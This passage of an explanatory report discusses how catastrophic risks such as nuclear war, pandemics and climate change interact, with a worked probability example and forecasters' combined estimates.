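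Warming could add to the danger of war, although experts rank it well below poverty and weak government as a cause of armed conflict. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global catastrophic risk 2024* (2024) also warns that rising seas and extreme weather endanger nuclear facilities. Flooding can cause an accident like the one at Fukushima in 2011, when a tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems. Such an accident would harm a region rather than the world, so the larger concern is a government having to deal with several such disasters at once.

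One catastrophe would not automatically lead to another, and some of its effects would reduce other risks. A war that stopped most air travel would slow the spread of a new virus, and one that shut down industry would cut emissions. Neither effect would make up for the war's damage.

An illustrative calculation shows why these links matter. Suppose that nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening this century, and that a severe pandemic has a 20% chance without a war and a 50% chance with one, because war disables outbreak control. The overall chance of a severe pandemic is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50%, or 23%. The chance of both disasters is 5%, compared with 2% if war had no effect on pandemics.

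The separate chances, 10% and 23%, add up to 33%, but the chance of at least one disaster is only 28%, because the sum counts the 5% chance of both twice. The link between the disasters does not change that 28%, but it more than doubles the chance of both. A list of separate risks could therefore look accurate and still understate the chance of both disasters happening, when help from unharmed countries would be hardest to find.

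Samotsvety deliberately let one event count under several headings, so a biological weapon designed with AI and used in a world war would count three times. The causes on its list, including several too unlikely to matter here, add up to about 98%. Leaving out world war, which is already included under war, and treating the remaining causes as independent gives about 61%. Overlap between the causes would lower this further.

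In the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe from nuclear war, pandemics, AI and natural disasters such as asteroids add up to about 8%, close to their 9% for any cause. For extinction, the separate estimates add up to less than 0.5%, but the estimate for any cause is 1%. Part of the difference may be because the superforecasters allowed for causes the Institute did not list, including climate change. Part may be because the medians of several questions don't necessarily add up to the median of the total.

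The risks can also rise together without one causing another. Willis and colleagues list interactions among hazards as one of four factors behind the changes in risk, along with the pace of technological change, weak international cooperation and the failure to advance human development. Poor relations between the great powers would make war more likely, slow the sharing of data on a new disease and hold back cuts in emissions. In the tournament, people who gave a high estimate for one hazard tended to give high estimates for the others, which may reflect a shared cause of this kind or just general pessimism.

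Measures against one hazard can also help against others. Willis and colleagues list stockpiles of food and medical supplies under nuclear war, but these would also better prepare a country for a pandemic that stopped trade, or for several major harvests failing in the same year.
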